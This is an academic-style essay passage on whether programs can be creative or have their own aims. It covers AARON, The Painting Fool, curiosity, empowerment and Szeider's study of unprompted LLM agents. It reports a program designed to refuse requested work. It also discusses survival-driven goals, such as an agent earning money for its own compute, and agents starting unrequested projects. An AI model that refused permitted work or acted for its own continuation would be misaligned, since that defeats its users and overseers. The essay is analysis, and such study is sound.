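1. Randomisation strings words together by chance, and one program produced a poem that began "sadistic ideal adopter". The result is almost certainly new and almost certainly worthless.
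2. Plagiarisation copies an existing haiku, in this case about a cricket that disturbs a sleeping child while a man smokes on the porch. The poem is good but not new.
3. Memorisation stores the examples in another form and reproduces them, sometimes with errors. The sleeping child might become "creeping mold". The program cannot tell whether an error has improved the poem.
4. Generalisation learns patterns from the examples, such as which parts of speech go where, and favours 17 syllables and words about nature. This could lead to the line "a fish blows or falls". Ventura finds a limited, implicit intention here, because the design pushes the program away from copying and towards acceptable haiku.
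5. Filtration adds a scoring function and rejects poems that score too low. A fish that blows might fail for lack of sense, while "a tree drinks or sleeps" might pass.
6. Inception adds general knowledge, including how words relate to each other and how metaphors work. The tree becomes an old oak that dozes while insects hum.
7. Creation adds perception. The program can look at the haiku on the page or listen to someone read it aloud, and judge how it flows.

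Only the first of these poems came from a program. Ventura found or wrote the others, so they illustrate the ranking but are not evidence for it.

Ventura lists five possible places to draw the line between mere generation and something better. The most lenient requires only that the program has some knowledge, and the strictest requires that its novelty and value are both intentional. He says that both are first explicitly intentional at filtration, where a program filters its own work, provided that the scoring function measures both. Such a program is therefore not a mere generator, even by the strictest standard.

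This is a low standard for intention. A program that keeps trying until a poem scores well enough is goal-directed, since it works towards a result and continues when an attempt fails. But if a programmer wrote the scoring function, the program is pursuing somebody else's goal, as AARON did. Ventura describes putting knowledge into a program without leaving the designer's "fingerprints" on the results as a challenge for the future.

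It is also unclear why filtering should matter so much. Ventura compares a program that generates words at random and rejects everything that isn't a good haiku with one that chooses a theme, finds suitable words, and arranges them. Given enough time and vocabulary, both could produce the same poems from the same knowledge of haiku. They would differ only in where that knowledge is held and how much each program could explain about its method. A ranking that puts filtration above generalisation could therefore favour a program that generates mostly bad poems and discards them over one that writes good poems the first time.

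### The two Lovelace Tests

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed the Lovelace Test in 2001 in response to Lovelace's objection. A program passes if it produces something that its designers cannot explain by appealing to its architecture, stored knowledge and basic functions. The program must be able to repeat the process that produced the result, which rules out hardware faults. The designers may take their time and consult their notes. Brutus, a storytelling program that Bringsjord and Ferrucci had developed, fails the test because they know how it produces its stories.

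An obvious objection to the test is that a system can be hard to explain without being creative. An image classifier may consistently label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon without its designers knowing why, but nobody would call this creative. The test also makes a program's creativity depend on what people know about it. When Lindsey and colleagues found signs of "rabbit" inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, they partly explained how it wrote its couplet. It would be odd if this made the model less creative, since the model had not changed.

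Bringsjord and his colleagues could reply that the test is about credit. If designers can work out a story from what they put into the program, it is reasonable to credit them with it. But if they can't, the story might belong to the program, the people who wrote its training data, or nobody.

It isn't clear what would count as explaining a large neural network's output. Developers can describe how they trained a language model and how it draws each word, and in principle they could repeat every calculation. If that counts as an explanation, no language model can pass a test that requires output its developers can't explain. If they have to say why the model wrote "heron" instead of "frog", most models pass easily, including bad ones.

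Mark Riedl published a revised version of the Lovelace Test, Lovelace 2.0, in 2014. A human judge chooses a type of work and any set of constraints that can be put into words. For example, the judge might ask for a story in which aliens abduct a boy and the girl who loves him saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee checks that the task is realistic for an average person. The program passes if the judge is satisfied that it has produced the right type of work and met the constraints. The judge can then set a harder task, and programs can be compared by how many rounds they pass.

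Lovelace 2.0 is much easier to apply, and nobody has to know how the program works. It tests novelty to some extent, because a judge can combine constraints that no existing story satisfies. But the judge sets every goal and doesn't have to find the story good or surprising. The test therefore rewards following instructions, which one would also expect an extremely capable reactive system to do. Current language models routinely handle requests like the one about the cat.

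### A language model that revises its own work

Suppose a user asks a current language model for an original haiku about a pond. A short program has the model write ten drafts, criticise them and revise the best one. The program repeats the criticism and revision until the model rates its own poem at least 8 out of 10.

By Ritchie's criteria, nearly all the poems would be typical and many would probably be good. Novelty would be harder to establish, because the inspiring set would have to include all the model's training text, which outsiders usually cannot search. The criticism and revision would affect the assessment only by changing the poems, so the same poems written by the same model in a single attempt would be rated identically.

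In Ventura's ranking, a model that writes one haiku and stops seems to belong at generalisation. Adding a revision loop takes it to inception, because it then filters its work and draws on a great deal of general knowledge. If it can also listen to a recording of the haiku, it might reach creation. A few dozen lines of code have then raised it two or three ranks without changing the network. The higher rank is partly fair, because the model and the loop together can correct mistakes that a single attempt would leave in. But the ranking underrates what a model can do without a loop. The Qwen-3 models that returned to their original rhyme in the middle of a line corrected themselves without a separate stage of criticism.

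The version that revises also rates higher on the tripod, provided that its criticism amounts to appreciation. A language model can easily fake appreciation, since it can write a plausible review of any poem. Researchers could check by secretly replacing its criticisms with criticisms of a different poem. If the revisions improved the haiku just as much, the improvement would come from the extra attempts and not from the model's judgment of its work.

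It also matters who decides when the poem is finished. Linkola, Guckelsberger and Kantosalo, in *Action Selection in the Creative Systems Framework*, point out that in many existing systems a user or designer stops the process when satisfied. They model a creative agent that assesses the value, validity and novelty of both its idea and the work that expresses it, and decides for itself when to stop. A loop that always ran for three rounds would not meet this description, and would be like Gaut's child, who never knows when to stop painting. The loop in the example stops when the model's own score reaches 8, but somebody else chose that threshold. A good test would be to give it an excellent haiku as a first draft and see whether it stops without changing the poem.

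Evaluators could apply SPECS correctly and still reach opposite conclusions. Those who agree with Holyoak that human creativity depends on emotion and subjective experience might include emotional involvement in their standards, and would probably fail the model. Others who want verses for greeting cards might leave intention out altogether.

Under FACE, the model could get credit for all four kinds of act. Developers had to build the newspaper poetry program's templates, aesthetics and commentary separately, but a language model can supply all of these in response to a few sentences. The source of the aesthetic matters. If the user explains what makes a haiku original, the model is only applying the user's standard, but if the user just writes "original", the model has to decide what that means. It might avoid frogs, because Bashō's famous haiku is about a frog jumping into an old pond.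 This would be a small aesthetic decision of its own, in service of the user's goal.

A model asked for an original haiku about a pond might write about a car park instead, on the grounds that ponds are too conventional. This could count as a more ambitious aesthetic under FACE, but the model would fail Lovelace 2.0 because it didn't write about the requested subject.

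## Programs built to act on aims of their own

A model doesn't gain an aim of its own by ignoring its instructions. If it writes about a car park when someone asks for a pond, the car park might come from a random draw, or from a programmer who thought disobedience would look creative. For about half a century, artists and researchers have tried to build programs that could more plausibly be said to have their own aims. Two of the best known of these programs make paintings.

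### AARON

Harold Cohen began AARON to find the minimum condition under which a set of marks functions as an image, not to build an artist. His first answer, which he recalls in *The Further Exploits of AARON, Painter* (Cohen, 1994), was that viewers have to believe the marks were made on purpose by a person or something like one. So AARON had to draw in a way that looked purposeful.

In *What is an Image?*, Cohen describes an early version of his drawing program AARON, which had about 300 rules arranged in levels. The top level controlled how a drawing started and when it finished. The levels below found space for each figure and planned it, and the lowest ones moved the pen. To draw a line, the program set where the line would start and end and its direction at each end, but not the path in between. It put an imaginary signpost a little way ahead, steered the pen towards it, and set up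 another before the pen got there. Cohen compares this to a driver continually correcting the steering while turning off a main road into a narrow driveway.

AARON was therefore directed by a goal when it drew a line, but hardly at all when it drew a whole picture. In Cohen's words, "No single part knows what the drawing should turn out to be like". The program started each drawing with no memory of earlier ones, and it could not judge one drawing better than another. The Whitney Museum's *Harold Cohen* mentions feedback inside the program that evaluated the "success" of a composition. This fits Cohen's account if "success" means something modest, such as whether there was room for another figure, which AARON did check.

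Later versions of AARON planned more before drawing. By the early 1990s, one part of the program posed figures in an imagined three-dimensional space before another part drew them. The plan might specify only that a figure was seated, and lower levels then worked out where its weight should rest and how its limbs should bend. Because AARON never erased anything, it had to draw the nearest things first. Under one simplified rule, it drew the arm before the torso if the left wrist was nearer than the elbow, the elbow was nearer than the shoulder, and the wrist had crossed in front of the body. Specifying "seated" resembles one of Allen's planning intentions, since it settles the kind of picture and leaves the particulars open.

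For years AARON only drew, and Cohen coloured some of the drawings by hand. He had trouble writing rules for colour until he remembered telling his students that a colour's lightness matters more than its hue. By the end of 1992 AARON could colour its own pictures on a screen. Cohen then began to use these pictures as colour sketches for his paintings, sometimes following them closely.

It was Cohen, however, who was interested in seated figures and brightness, and who decided to move on to something else. D'Inverno and McCormack concluded that AARON was not autonomous for much the same reason. Cohen himself wrote in the early paper that "AARON is not an artist", and in 1994 he still declined to say that it was creative or could think, claiming only that it did some things that people had assumed required thought.

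### The Painting Fool and DARCI

Simon Colton hoped that people would one day take his program, The Painting Fool, seriously as an artist in its own right, but critics had told him that it lacked intentions. For a festival in a Paris gallery in July 2013, he and Dan Ventura had the program choose an aim for each portrait it painted. Their paper *You Can't Know my Mind* describes how it did so.

While it waited for a sitter, the program read articles from the Guardian and scored how upbeat or downbeat each one was compared with the rest. The average score of ten recent articles put it into one of six simulated moods: very positive, positive, experimental, reflective, negative or very negative. The mood determined which adjectives the program could choose. In a positive mood it might try to paint a "bright" portrait and ask the sitter to smile, and in a negative one it might try for "bleary"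 or "chilling" and ask for a sad face. In a reflective mood it went back to an adjective it had previously failed to convey.

To aim for a bleary portrait, the program needed a way to measure how bleary a picture was. It used DARCI, a Brigham Young University program that makes and critiques images. Volunteers on DARCI's website had chosen adjectives that did or did not describe the pictures shown there, according to Colton, Halskov and colleagues in *The Painting Fool Sees! New Projects with the Automated Painter*. One snapshot of the data contained about 33,000 of these labels for some 2,500 pictures. DARCI trained a separate neural network for each adjective. Each network takes 102 measurements of a picture's colour, lighting, texture and shape, and gives a number between 0 and 1 for how well the adjective fits.

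The Painting Fool inherited 236 of these networks, but its developers considered only 65 usable. Most of the others gave nearly the same score to everything the program painted. The developers also removed networks that made obvious mistakes, such as rating a green picture as redder than a red one.

Once it had an adjective, the program photographed the sitter, applied an image filter that suited the adjective, and added an abstract background. The result was its "conception" of the portrait. It then painted the portrait on a screen in simulated pencil, pastel or paint, and used the adjective's network to score both pictures. If the conception scored 0.60 for "bleary", a portrait that scored between 0.57 and 0.63 was satisfactory, one above 0.63 was a success, and one above 0.66 was a great achievement. The program printed its verdict on the back of the portrait. It also adjusted the chance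 of using the same technique for that adjective again, and so learned that pencils were good for bleary portraits and paints for busy ones.

The Painting Fool clearly planned in advance, because the conception existed before the portrait and shaped it. The program could print the conception next to the finished portrait, so nobody has to infer the plan from signs inside a neural network. It was worse at adjusting as it painted. If a portrait was going wrong, the program could learn something for the next one but could not fix the current one. A later version tried ten styles on each region of a picture and kept the one whose scores best matched the original photograph.

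### The refusals

The Painting Fool did turn people away because of its mood, but only in the worst of its six moods, "very negative". It then told the sitter to go away and printed an explanation that quoted the gloomiest phrase from the gloomiest article. Smithsonian Magazine's *These Abstract Portraits Were Painted By An Artificial Intelligence Program* reproduces one explanation, which blamed an article about "terrified residents" after an earthquake in Italy. In *The Painting Fool*, an article for general readers, Colton recalls several times when the team desperately wanted a portrait of a VIP and the program refused.

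The program acted against what its makers wanted at the time, but they had written the rule that made it refuse. Colton says they hoped the refusals would emphasise its independence. The refusals show how easy it is to imitate the freedom not to make art, which McCormack and colleagues thought a real artist must have.

Colton and colleagues say openly that they moved their own intentions to a "meta-level". They intended the program to paint portraits, entertain people and learn about its own painting styles, but left the aim of each portrait to the program. This is a real difference from AARON, because no person decided that a particular portrait should be bleary. But Colton and Ventura had decided how moods worked, what each mood led to, and why the program should have moods.

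### Asking why

Guckelsberger and colleagues test this by imagining a program that can discuss its work without limit but must answer truthfully, and repeatedly asking it why. The Painting Fool could say that it painted a portrait a certain way because a newspaper article had put it in a certain mood, and that it was reading the newspaper because its programmer had told it to. The programmer wanted it to have an interesting backstory so that it would appear more creative. Guckelsberger and colleagues call this circular, because the reason for the creative behaviour is that it looks creative. They doubt that any program in 2017 could have done better.

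In 2015, Michael Cook and Colton tried to give programs a better way to explain their choices. They developed a method that lets a program write code for its own preferences, for example among colours. The method keeps these preferences consistent enough to be believable, and they are neither chosen at random each time nor written by the programmer. The Painting Fool could then truthfully say that it had used blue because it prefers blue. But if someone asked why it had invented that preference, or why its preferences had to be consistent, the answer would again be that its designers wanted it to seem believable.

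A program that invents its own preferences is at least predictable in a way that nobody chose. If it has preferred blue for a hundred paintings, that preference explains the next one. But nothing else in the program depends on the preference. If someone replaced it with a preference for orange, the program would carry on as before and have no reason to restore the old one.

Colton has also suggested that programs should make art about things that have happened to them. In *From Computational Creativity to Creative AI and Back Again*, he presents a short poem he wrote called "Childbirth" and changes his account of its author from a woman to a man, then to a convicted paedophile, and finally to a computer program. Each change alters what the poem seems to mean, and the last removes much of its meaning. He concludes that a program shouldn't pretend to have had human experiences but could express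 its own. The Painting Fool, for instance, has painted people in half a dozen countries. Drawing on such experiences would give a program something honest to paint about without giving it a reason to paint.

In *Twenty-Five Years of The Painting Fool Project*, Colton and Pérez Ferrer (2026) say that after projects like the one in Paris, critics complained less that the program lacked autonomy in how it works, but the harder question of its motivation remained. Colton and Pérez Ferrer still think it reasonable to say that the creativity comes more from the programmer than from the program.

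### Changing one's own standards

Kyle Jennings had proposed a less demanding test in 2010. He compared a program that applies its programmer's standards to an apprentice who slavishly follows a master's taste. To go beyond this, he argued, a program needs creative autonomy, which has three conditions:

- **Autonomous evaluation:** the program can decide how much it likes a work without asking anyone.
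- **Autonomous change:** it starts and guides changes to its standards without anyone telling it when or how.
- **Non-randomness:** neither its evaluations nor the changes are purely random, although chance can play a part, for example in breaking ties.

The Painting Fool of 2013 met the first condition, since it could score a portrait for bleariness by itself. It failed the second because its experience changed which technique it used to make a portrait bleary, but not what it counted as bleary or whether bleariness was worth achieving. A program that invented its own preferences would also fail the second condition if it never revised them.

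Jennings did not want to isolate programs from people, because human artists develop their taste largely by reacting to others. He imagined a program that starts with no taste and learns what several critics like. It likes some critics more than others and needs self-confidence, which depends partly on remembering past successes. Suppose a critic it trusts once praised its sparse grey landscape but now dismisses a very similar picture. If the program only updates its model of the critic, its landscape loses value and its confidence drops. It can avoid this by adopting a standard of its own by which the landscape is still good. It might also acquire standards by inventing plausible reasons for its judgements, as people do, and later following them.

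According to Jennings, a program's standards are autonomous if no outsider could manoeuvre it into adopting standards the outsider had chosen. A lone critic could easily do this by provoking changes until the results were satisfactory, but it might be practically impossible if the program had many critics. This remained a conjecture because Jennings had not built such a society of critics.

This test is useful because researchers could carry it out, by trying to steer a program's taste and measuring how often they succeed. It is also more reasonable than a test that requires a program to refuse requests. Jennings pointed out that a program that had developed its own taste in music would be no less impressive if it could not turn down a request for a jovial tune. But being hard to steer doesn't show that a program has aims, since nobody can steer the weather either. Jennings accepted this,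 and described the changes in his imagined program as more accidental than deliberate.

### Curiosity

A curious program comes closer to changing direction on purpose, because it looks for new things instead of changing only when a critic disturbs it. Rob Saunders developed several programs of this kind. In *The Digital Clockwork Muse* (2001), software agents search for novel artworks, show one another the ones they find interesting, and reward the agents that found them. In his later project Curious Whispers, small robots play tunes and listen to each other. People can join in on a three-button synthesiser, and a robot adopts any of their tunes that it finds interesting.

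The robots compare each tune with those they have heard before. Their interest follows what psychologists call a Wundt curve, which rises as a tune becomes less familiar and falls once it becomes too strange, so they ignore both tunes they have heard many times and tunes unlike any they know. If no other robot plays anything interesting, a robot makes up its own tunes. What a robot looks for depends on what it has heard, so two identical robots could develop different tastes.

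Grace and Maher, in *Specific curiosity as a cause and consequence of transformational creativity*, object that most curiosity models look for anything new, and they want a program that becomes curious about something specific. Their main example is a hypothetical program that studies recipes on a website and adds its own. For each recipe *a*, it estimates *l*(*a*), the likelihood of finding such a recipe, and *c*(*a*), its confidence in that estimate, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

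Suppose one of the first recipes the program sees has to cook for eight hours. The program rates this as unlikely, but with little confidence because it has seen so few recipes, so it just learns that some dishes cook slowly. Later, after thousands of mostly Western recipes, it has high confidence that ginger belongs in cakes and biscuits, and then it finds ginger and soy chicken. The estimated likelihood, *l*, is now close to 0, while the confidence, *c*, is close to 1. A recipe counts as surprising only when *l* is low and *c* is high.

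Surprise can then give the program a goal. The program had confidently ruled out combining a sauce thickened with butter and flour with the kind of spices found in a curry, but chicken paprikash does this. The program identifies which of its expectations were wrong and, for a while, looks for other recipes that violate them. These might include the same kind of sauce with chocolate, or a curry baked in a pie. If one of these recipes is good, Grace and Maher call it intentional creativity, whereas a good recipe found by chance would be serendipity.

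This neatly answers the puzzle about intending something new. The program can aim to break a particular expectation without having the curry pie in mind, much as Allen's chemist could look for a faster battery without having thought of a cracked coating. The goal comes from what the program has learned rather than from a list someone gave it. However, Grace and Maher had not built the recipe program, so their paper shows how a program could form such a goal but not how good its recipes would be.

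Guckelsberger and colleagues are not satisfied with curiosity as a source of goals, and ask why an agent should be curious at all instead of hiding in a dark room. In Curious Whispers, nothing depends on whether a robot hears an interesting tune, and somebody chose the curve that makes it prefer moderately unfamiliar ones. The recipe program's choice of a curry pie could be explained by two or three good reasons about sauces and spices, but beyond those the only reason is that its designers made surprises worth pursuing. This explanation is still much better than The Painting Fool's, because none of its steps is there for appearance's sake.

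### Survival as the source of goals

Guckelsberger and colleagues think that the explanation for why a program acts can end in the program itself if it must act to continue existing. They take this idea from a 2009 framework by Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke, part of an attempt to identify what living things have that robots lack. Unlike a stone, a cell falls apart unless it keeps taking in energy and repairing itself, so some things are good or bad for the cell whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, a system's goals are its own only if they serve its continued existence as a distinct system.

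The proposal has two conditions. The first, constitutive autonomy, requires the system's own activity to produce and maintain whatever makes it a distinct thing. A cell's chemistry, for example, builds the membrane that keeps the chemistry together. This condition is all or nothing, since a system either holds together or it doesn't. The second, adaptivity, requires the system to detect when it is getting closer to the limits of what it can survive, and to slow or reverse that drift before it reaches them. A bacterium that swims towards food while it still has reserves is adaptive.

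Guckelsberger and colleagues argue that any system that meets both conditions must be creative in a minimal way, which they call adaptive creativity. Its surroundings will eventually disturb it in a way it has not met before, and it cannot have a defence ready for every disturbance because each defence uses energy and material. To keep existing, it therefore has to respond in new ways. These responses are both new and valuable to the system itself, so they meet the standard definition of creativity without an audience.

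But they make novelty too easy to achieve. They count behaviour as novel if the system responds differently to a familiar disturbance or responds to one it has never met. The second possibility seems to include a bacterium that meets a new poison and swims away exactly as it does from every other poison. Requiring a response that the system has not used before would exclude this case, but it would also mean that many living things survive for long periods without being creative.

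### Empowerment

To turn the theory into a program, its designers need something that the program can calculate. Guckelsberger and colleagues favour empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses. Formally it is

*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

where *A* is the agent's next action or sequence of actions, *S* is what it senses afterwards, and *I*(*A*; *S*) is the information that *S* carries about *A*, in bits. The maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could distribute its choices among the available actions. If every action has a certain outcome, this simplifies to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes that the agent can bring about.

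Suppose a robot moves around a grid and senses only which square it is on. At each step it can move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. If it drives into a wall, it doesn't move.

| Position | Squares within one step | Bits | Squares within two steps | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a large room | 5 | 2.32 | 13 | 3.70 |
| Corner of the room | 3 | 1.58 | 6 | 2.58 |
| End of a long corridor | 2 | 1.00 | 3 | 1.58 |
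| Walled in on all sides | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A robot that maximises empowerment will leave a corridor for open floor, although nobody has told it that corridors are bad. Empowerment measures how much control the robot has over where it ends up. If the floor were so slippery that every action sent the robot to a random neighbouring square, it would visit many squares but have zero empowerment, because its choice of action would not affect where it went.

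Empowerment is linked to survival because a dead or broken agent can't affect anything. Suppose the robot in the middle of the room has only enough charge left for one move. Looking two steps ahead, it can now reach 5 squares instead of 13, so its empowerment has fallen from 3.70 to 2.32 bits, and it has a reason to find a charger. If it looked only one step ahead, its empowerment wouldn't fall until the battery was empty. Guckelsberger and Salge showed in simulations that agents which maximise empowerment adapt in this way.

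Yet an instruction to maximise empowerment is as much the designer's choice as an instruction to be curious. If someone asked the robot why it wanted to keep its options open, its answer would have to refer to its programmer. Empowerment at most helps a system to preserve itself. The system would still have to meet the condition of constitutive autonomy, and a simulated robot does not meet it just by having a number that represents its battery. Guckelsberger and colleagues recognise that somebody would need to build a physical agent that can really cease to exist and can act to prevent it. They also share Froese and Ziemke's caution that the two conditions may not be enough for intentional agency.

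### Whether human goals pass the test

The conditions may not be necessary either. People do many things that don't help them survive and some that shorten their lives, as when a painter ruins his health to finish a picture. A hunger striker's goal is very much her own, probably more so than her goal of eating on an ordinary day.

A defender of the proposal could say that a person maintains an identity as well as a body, and that the hunger striker would lose her identity if she gave in. This is psychologically plausible, but it makes the theory much less informative, because a person's identity in this sense consists largely of what she cares about. Her goals would then count as her own when they help to preserve someone who has those goals.

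Strictly applied, the repeated "why?" also rules out survival. People want to stay alive largely because their ancestors, who wanted the same, left more descendants than those who did not. So the explanation leads outside the person, just as The Painting Fool's leads outside the program. Evolution, unlike Colton, has no purposes, so a person's wish to live is at least not somebody else's goal. But this can't be what makes a goal one's own. Suppose biologists build a bacterium from scratch to clean up oil spills. It maintains itself, avoids poisons and swims towards oil, exactly like a natural bacterium that eats oil. By Guckelsberger and colleagues' two conditions, its goals are its own, even though they all serve the biologists. If that is right, a program's goals don't necessarily belong to its designer just because they came from the designer.

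People can usually give only a few reasons for a choice before they run out. A painter might say that she used so much yellow because she loves the light of late afternoon. If someone asks why she loves it, she may mention a childhood by the sea or a teacher who admired Turner, or she may just shrug. The childhood and the teacher are causes from outside her. Guckelsberger and colleagues accept that human values come partly from other people, and think programs differ because their values come entirely from other people. But it is hard to identify any part of the painter's love of yellow that originated with her, and a need to survive is unlikely to be the source of such a part.

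A better way to distinguish her from The Painting Fool is by what she can do with the preference now that she has it. If she learns that she likes yellow only because a teacher once praised it, she may be embarrassed and give it up, or decide that the teacher was right. In either case she judges the preference by other things she cares about. The Painting Fool could not have done this with an invented liking for blue, because it had nothing to judge the liking by. This criterion is close to Jennings's requirement that a system should guide changes to its own standards, but adds that the system should have reasons for the changes. The system doesn't have to be alive, but it is less clear whether it has to care in the stronger sense that Haugeland said computers lack.

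### Language models without a task

Language models can write down reasons for changes in their judgments, and their training data includes many opinions about color. They are usually given a task, which makes it hard to tell what aims they would pursue without one. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) studied agents with no externally imposed task. Each agent was a language model that reasoned, acted and received its own feedback in a loop, and kept a memory between cycles. Szeider ran the experiment 18 times with six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google.

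Szeider found that the agents kept acting and that their behavior followed three patterns. Some agents systematically carried out projects over several cycles, some methodically investigated their own thinking, and others developed increasingly elaborate theories about their own nature. The pattern depended heavily on the model, and some models followed the same one in every run. Since there were only three runs per model on average, these results could overstate how consistent the models are.

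An agent that starts a project nobody requested and continues it for several cycles is pursuing a goal that no user gave it, but its setup still influences what it does. Szeider's framework supplied the loop, the memory and the feedback, and a language model computes nothing unless something starts each cycle. Any opening prompt is also an influence, because even telling a model that it may do as it likes suggests that it should do something. The agent can't sit idle like a person in a waiting room, since the loop requires it to produce text every cycle.

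Training probably explains most of the rest. If agents in the same framework behave differently depending on the model, the difference presumably comes from how developers trained the models. Developers reward models for finishing long pieces of work, so it isn't surprising that some start projects when left alone. The models were also trained on many essays and stories in which a machine wonders what it is. An agent that writes about this theme may be continuing the most familiar story about an idle AI.

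None of this makes the agents' aims merely their developers' aims. Colton and Ventura wanted The Painting Fool to have moods, but probably no one at the four companies wanted a model to spend its free time on theories about its own nature. But an unplanned tendency can be just a side effect, like a car's pull to the left. To find out whether it is more, researchers could use Jennings's test on an agent with a long memory. They could let it work for weeks, expose it to several critics, and see whether it develops standards that it can defend and that no single critic can dictate. They would have to be careful about relying on the agent's own assessments, because when Szeider had the models evaluate the behaviour of agents, themselves included, each model showed stable biases that differed from those of the others.

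The agents would fail Guckelsberger and colleagues' standard however the experiment turned out, because their existence does not depend on anything they do. A developer could partly change this by making an agent earn the money for its computing time. The agent would then have to detect when its money was running low and find new ways to earn more, which looks like adaptivity. But people would still build and repair the computers, and an unchanged copy of the model would remain on a disk after the agent ran out of money.

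## How people decide whether a machine is creative

Most people who judge a program's work do not know where its goals came from or whether anything depends on the program achieving them. They still form opinions about its creativity, and researchers have run many experiments on what affects those opinions. The results are relevant to the dispute about intention because both sides appeal to how people ordinarily use the word "creative".

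### Moruzzi's survey

*Perceptions of Creativity in Artistic and Scientific Processes* (Moruzzi, 2022) describes an online survey from July 2021. Each of the 161 respondents read two short stories, one about painting a picture and one about developing a vaccine against COVID-19. The painter or scientist could be a human, an AI, two humans, or a human working with an AI. Respondents rated the creativity of the process from −3 ("not at all creative") to +3 ("very creative"), and the average for each story was 0.6. The table shows how the ratings differed from those for a single human.

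| | Painting | Vaccine | Both stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | −0.88 | −1.00 | −0.98 |
| Two humans | −0.54 | −0.74 | −0.68 |
| Human and AI | −0.18 | −0.58 | −0.39 |

The AI scored about one point lower than a human who did the same thing, a statistically significant difference in every column. Moruzzi had expected people to credit AI with creativity more readily in science than in art, because feelings seem to matter less in science, but concluded the opposite. However, the gaps in the two fields differ by only 0.12 points, and each has a standard error above 0.4, so the survey gives no real reason to think that art and science differ. More surprisingly, two humans scored lower than one. They didn't lack agency, so something else must affect the ratings too. Perhaps people think of creativity as something that happens in one person's head.

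The respondents were not typical of the public. Moruzzi recruited them through academic newsletters, and 157 of the 161 had been to university.

Participants rated both the creativity and the agency of a painter or scientist. *Creative Agents* (Moruzzi, 2023) reports that the two ratings were positively correlated and that both were significantly lower for machines. This summary does not give the strength of the correlation. It also notes that the answers might be different now that people talk to language models every day.

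A correlation between ratings of agency and creativity doesn't show that people first decide whether something is an agent and then infer whether it is creative. Suppose half the respondents dislike AI and give it 1 out of 7 for everything, while the other half like it and give it 5 for everything. The two ratings would be perfectly correlated, even though nobody had inferred one from the other. People might also infer agency from creativity, if they find a process creative and assume that whoever carried it out must have known what they were doing. Pearson and colleagues likewise note that the survey does not show that people attribute agency first.

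Moruzzi also varied how much agency the stories described, and readers were randomly assigned to versions, which in principle is a better method. But the versions differed in more than agency. The painter with agency selects a palette and stops when the picture is as good as it can be, while the painter without agency picks colours at random and suddenly lifts the brushes from the canvas. The scientist without agency tries every combination of the available knowledge, a kind of mechanical search that Gaut considers uncreative even in a human. Readers who gave the versions without agency a low rating might have been objecting to the randomness or the lack of judgement rather than the lack of agency.

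### The same work with a different label

Labelling experiments avoid some of these problems because the work stays the same and only people's beliefs about its maker change. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes sixteen such experiments by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, with 27,491 participants. Most of the texts were poems and stories by ChatGPT. The researchers told some readers this and told others that a person was the author.

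According to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a news item from Berg's business school, ratings fell by an average of 6.2 per cent when readers believed that AI was involved. A story that would have scored 5 out of 7 would therefore score about 4.7. The average combines ratings of creativity with ratings of such things as quality and enjoyment. The drop was small but very persistent. Raj and his colleagues tried stories about aliens and robots, articles praising the emotional abilities of machines, and software with a name and a gender, but nothing reliably reduced the penalty.

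One of their results is evidence against attributing the penalty to a lack of intention. When told that a person had used AI as a tool to write the story, readers judged it as harshly as when told that AI had written it alone. That person presumably had intentions for the story. Readers may have suspected that the person did little more than type a prompt, but in that case they were judging the person's effort as well as whether anyone meant anything by the story. Visual art may be different. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports that people valued art made jointly by a human and an AI less than human art but more than AI art. Whether they saw the human as the main creative agent depended largely on whether they were comparing the joint work with human art or with AI art.

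Raj and his colleagues think that readers rate writing lower when it is labeled as machine-written mainly because they find it less authentic. Authenticity ratings do statistically account for the lower scores. But the researchers did not vary authenticity separately from the label, and "inauthentic" may be little more than another way of saying that a machine wrote it.

de Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, combined the results of many labelling experiments. The AI label had a small negative effect on emotional and evaluative responses, such as liking and finding a picture beautiful, across 27 studies. It had a moderate negative effect on judgements about meaning and knowledge, across 26 studies. These include judgements of creativity, profundity and skill, as Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, explains.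 The effects varied a lot between studies. They were stronger among older people and in online experiments, and in some settings they nearly disappeared.

*Defending humankind* reports four experiments, with 1,708 participants, in which the same artwork seemed less creative to people who believed that AI had made it, and they felt less awe. Calling this a bias, as researchers usually do, assumes the product view of creativity. On the process view, people can reasonably change their minds about how creative a work is after learning how it came about, as they do when they learn that waves arranged the stones on a beach.

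That defence does not cover all of the label's effects. In six studies, De Rooij also found a small negative effect on how people perceive basic features such as colour and shape, which do not depend on who made the picture. So people seem to rate a picture somewhat lower on everything when they think it is by AI. This general tendency probably explains some of the drop in creativity ratings, though the larger effect on judgements of meaning suggests that it doesn't explain all of it.

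De Rooij adds that many of these experiments describe AI as an artist working alone, while real artists mostly use it as a material. People who see the label may therefore be reacting to the idea of machines replacing artists.

### Judging without a label

Outside experiments, pictures and poems often come without a reliable label, so people have to guess who made them. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed a public test that the blog Astral Codex Ten ran in late 2024. The 11,123 people who took it judged which of 50 pictures were by humans (24) and which were by AI (26). The median respondent got 60 per cent right, where guessing would get about 50. The blog also asked people to name a favourite, and the two pictures they chose most often were both by AI.

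People tended to think that a human had made the picture they liked best. Of the 9,152 respondents who judged their own favourite, 76.6 per cent said it was by a human. Other people said this about the same pictures 54.6 per cent of the time. The gap was 22.1 percentage points after Chen and colleagues allowed for differences between respondents and between pictures. It appeared for all 50 pictures and was about as large for favourites made by AI as for those made by humans, so it can't come mainly from people recognising famous paintings.

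The blog asked people for their favourite picture last, so some may have chosen from those they had already decided were made by humans. Chen and colleagues therefore reanalysed an experiment by Porter and Machery, in which 230 people rated ten poems and guessed the author of each only after rating it. Readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say that a human had written a poem for each extra point they gave it on a seven-point scale. This also held for the AI poems, which readers rated higher on average than the human ones.

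The simplest explanation is that people treat their enjoyment as evidence of a human mind. But believing that a person made something may also make it more enjoyable, and people like their answers to be consistent. Chen and colleagues also mention that sensing an intention in a picture may lead someone both to like it more and to think a human made it. This explanation would matter most for the dispute about intention, but their data can't separate it from the others.

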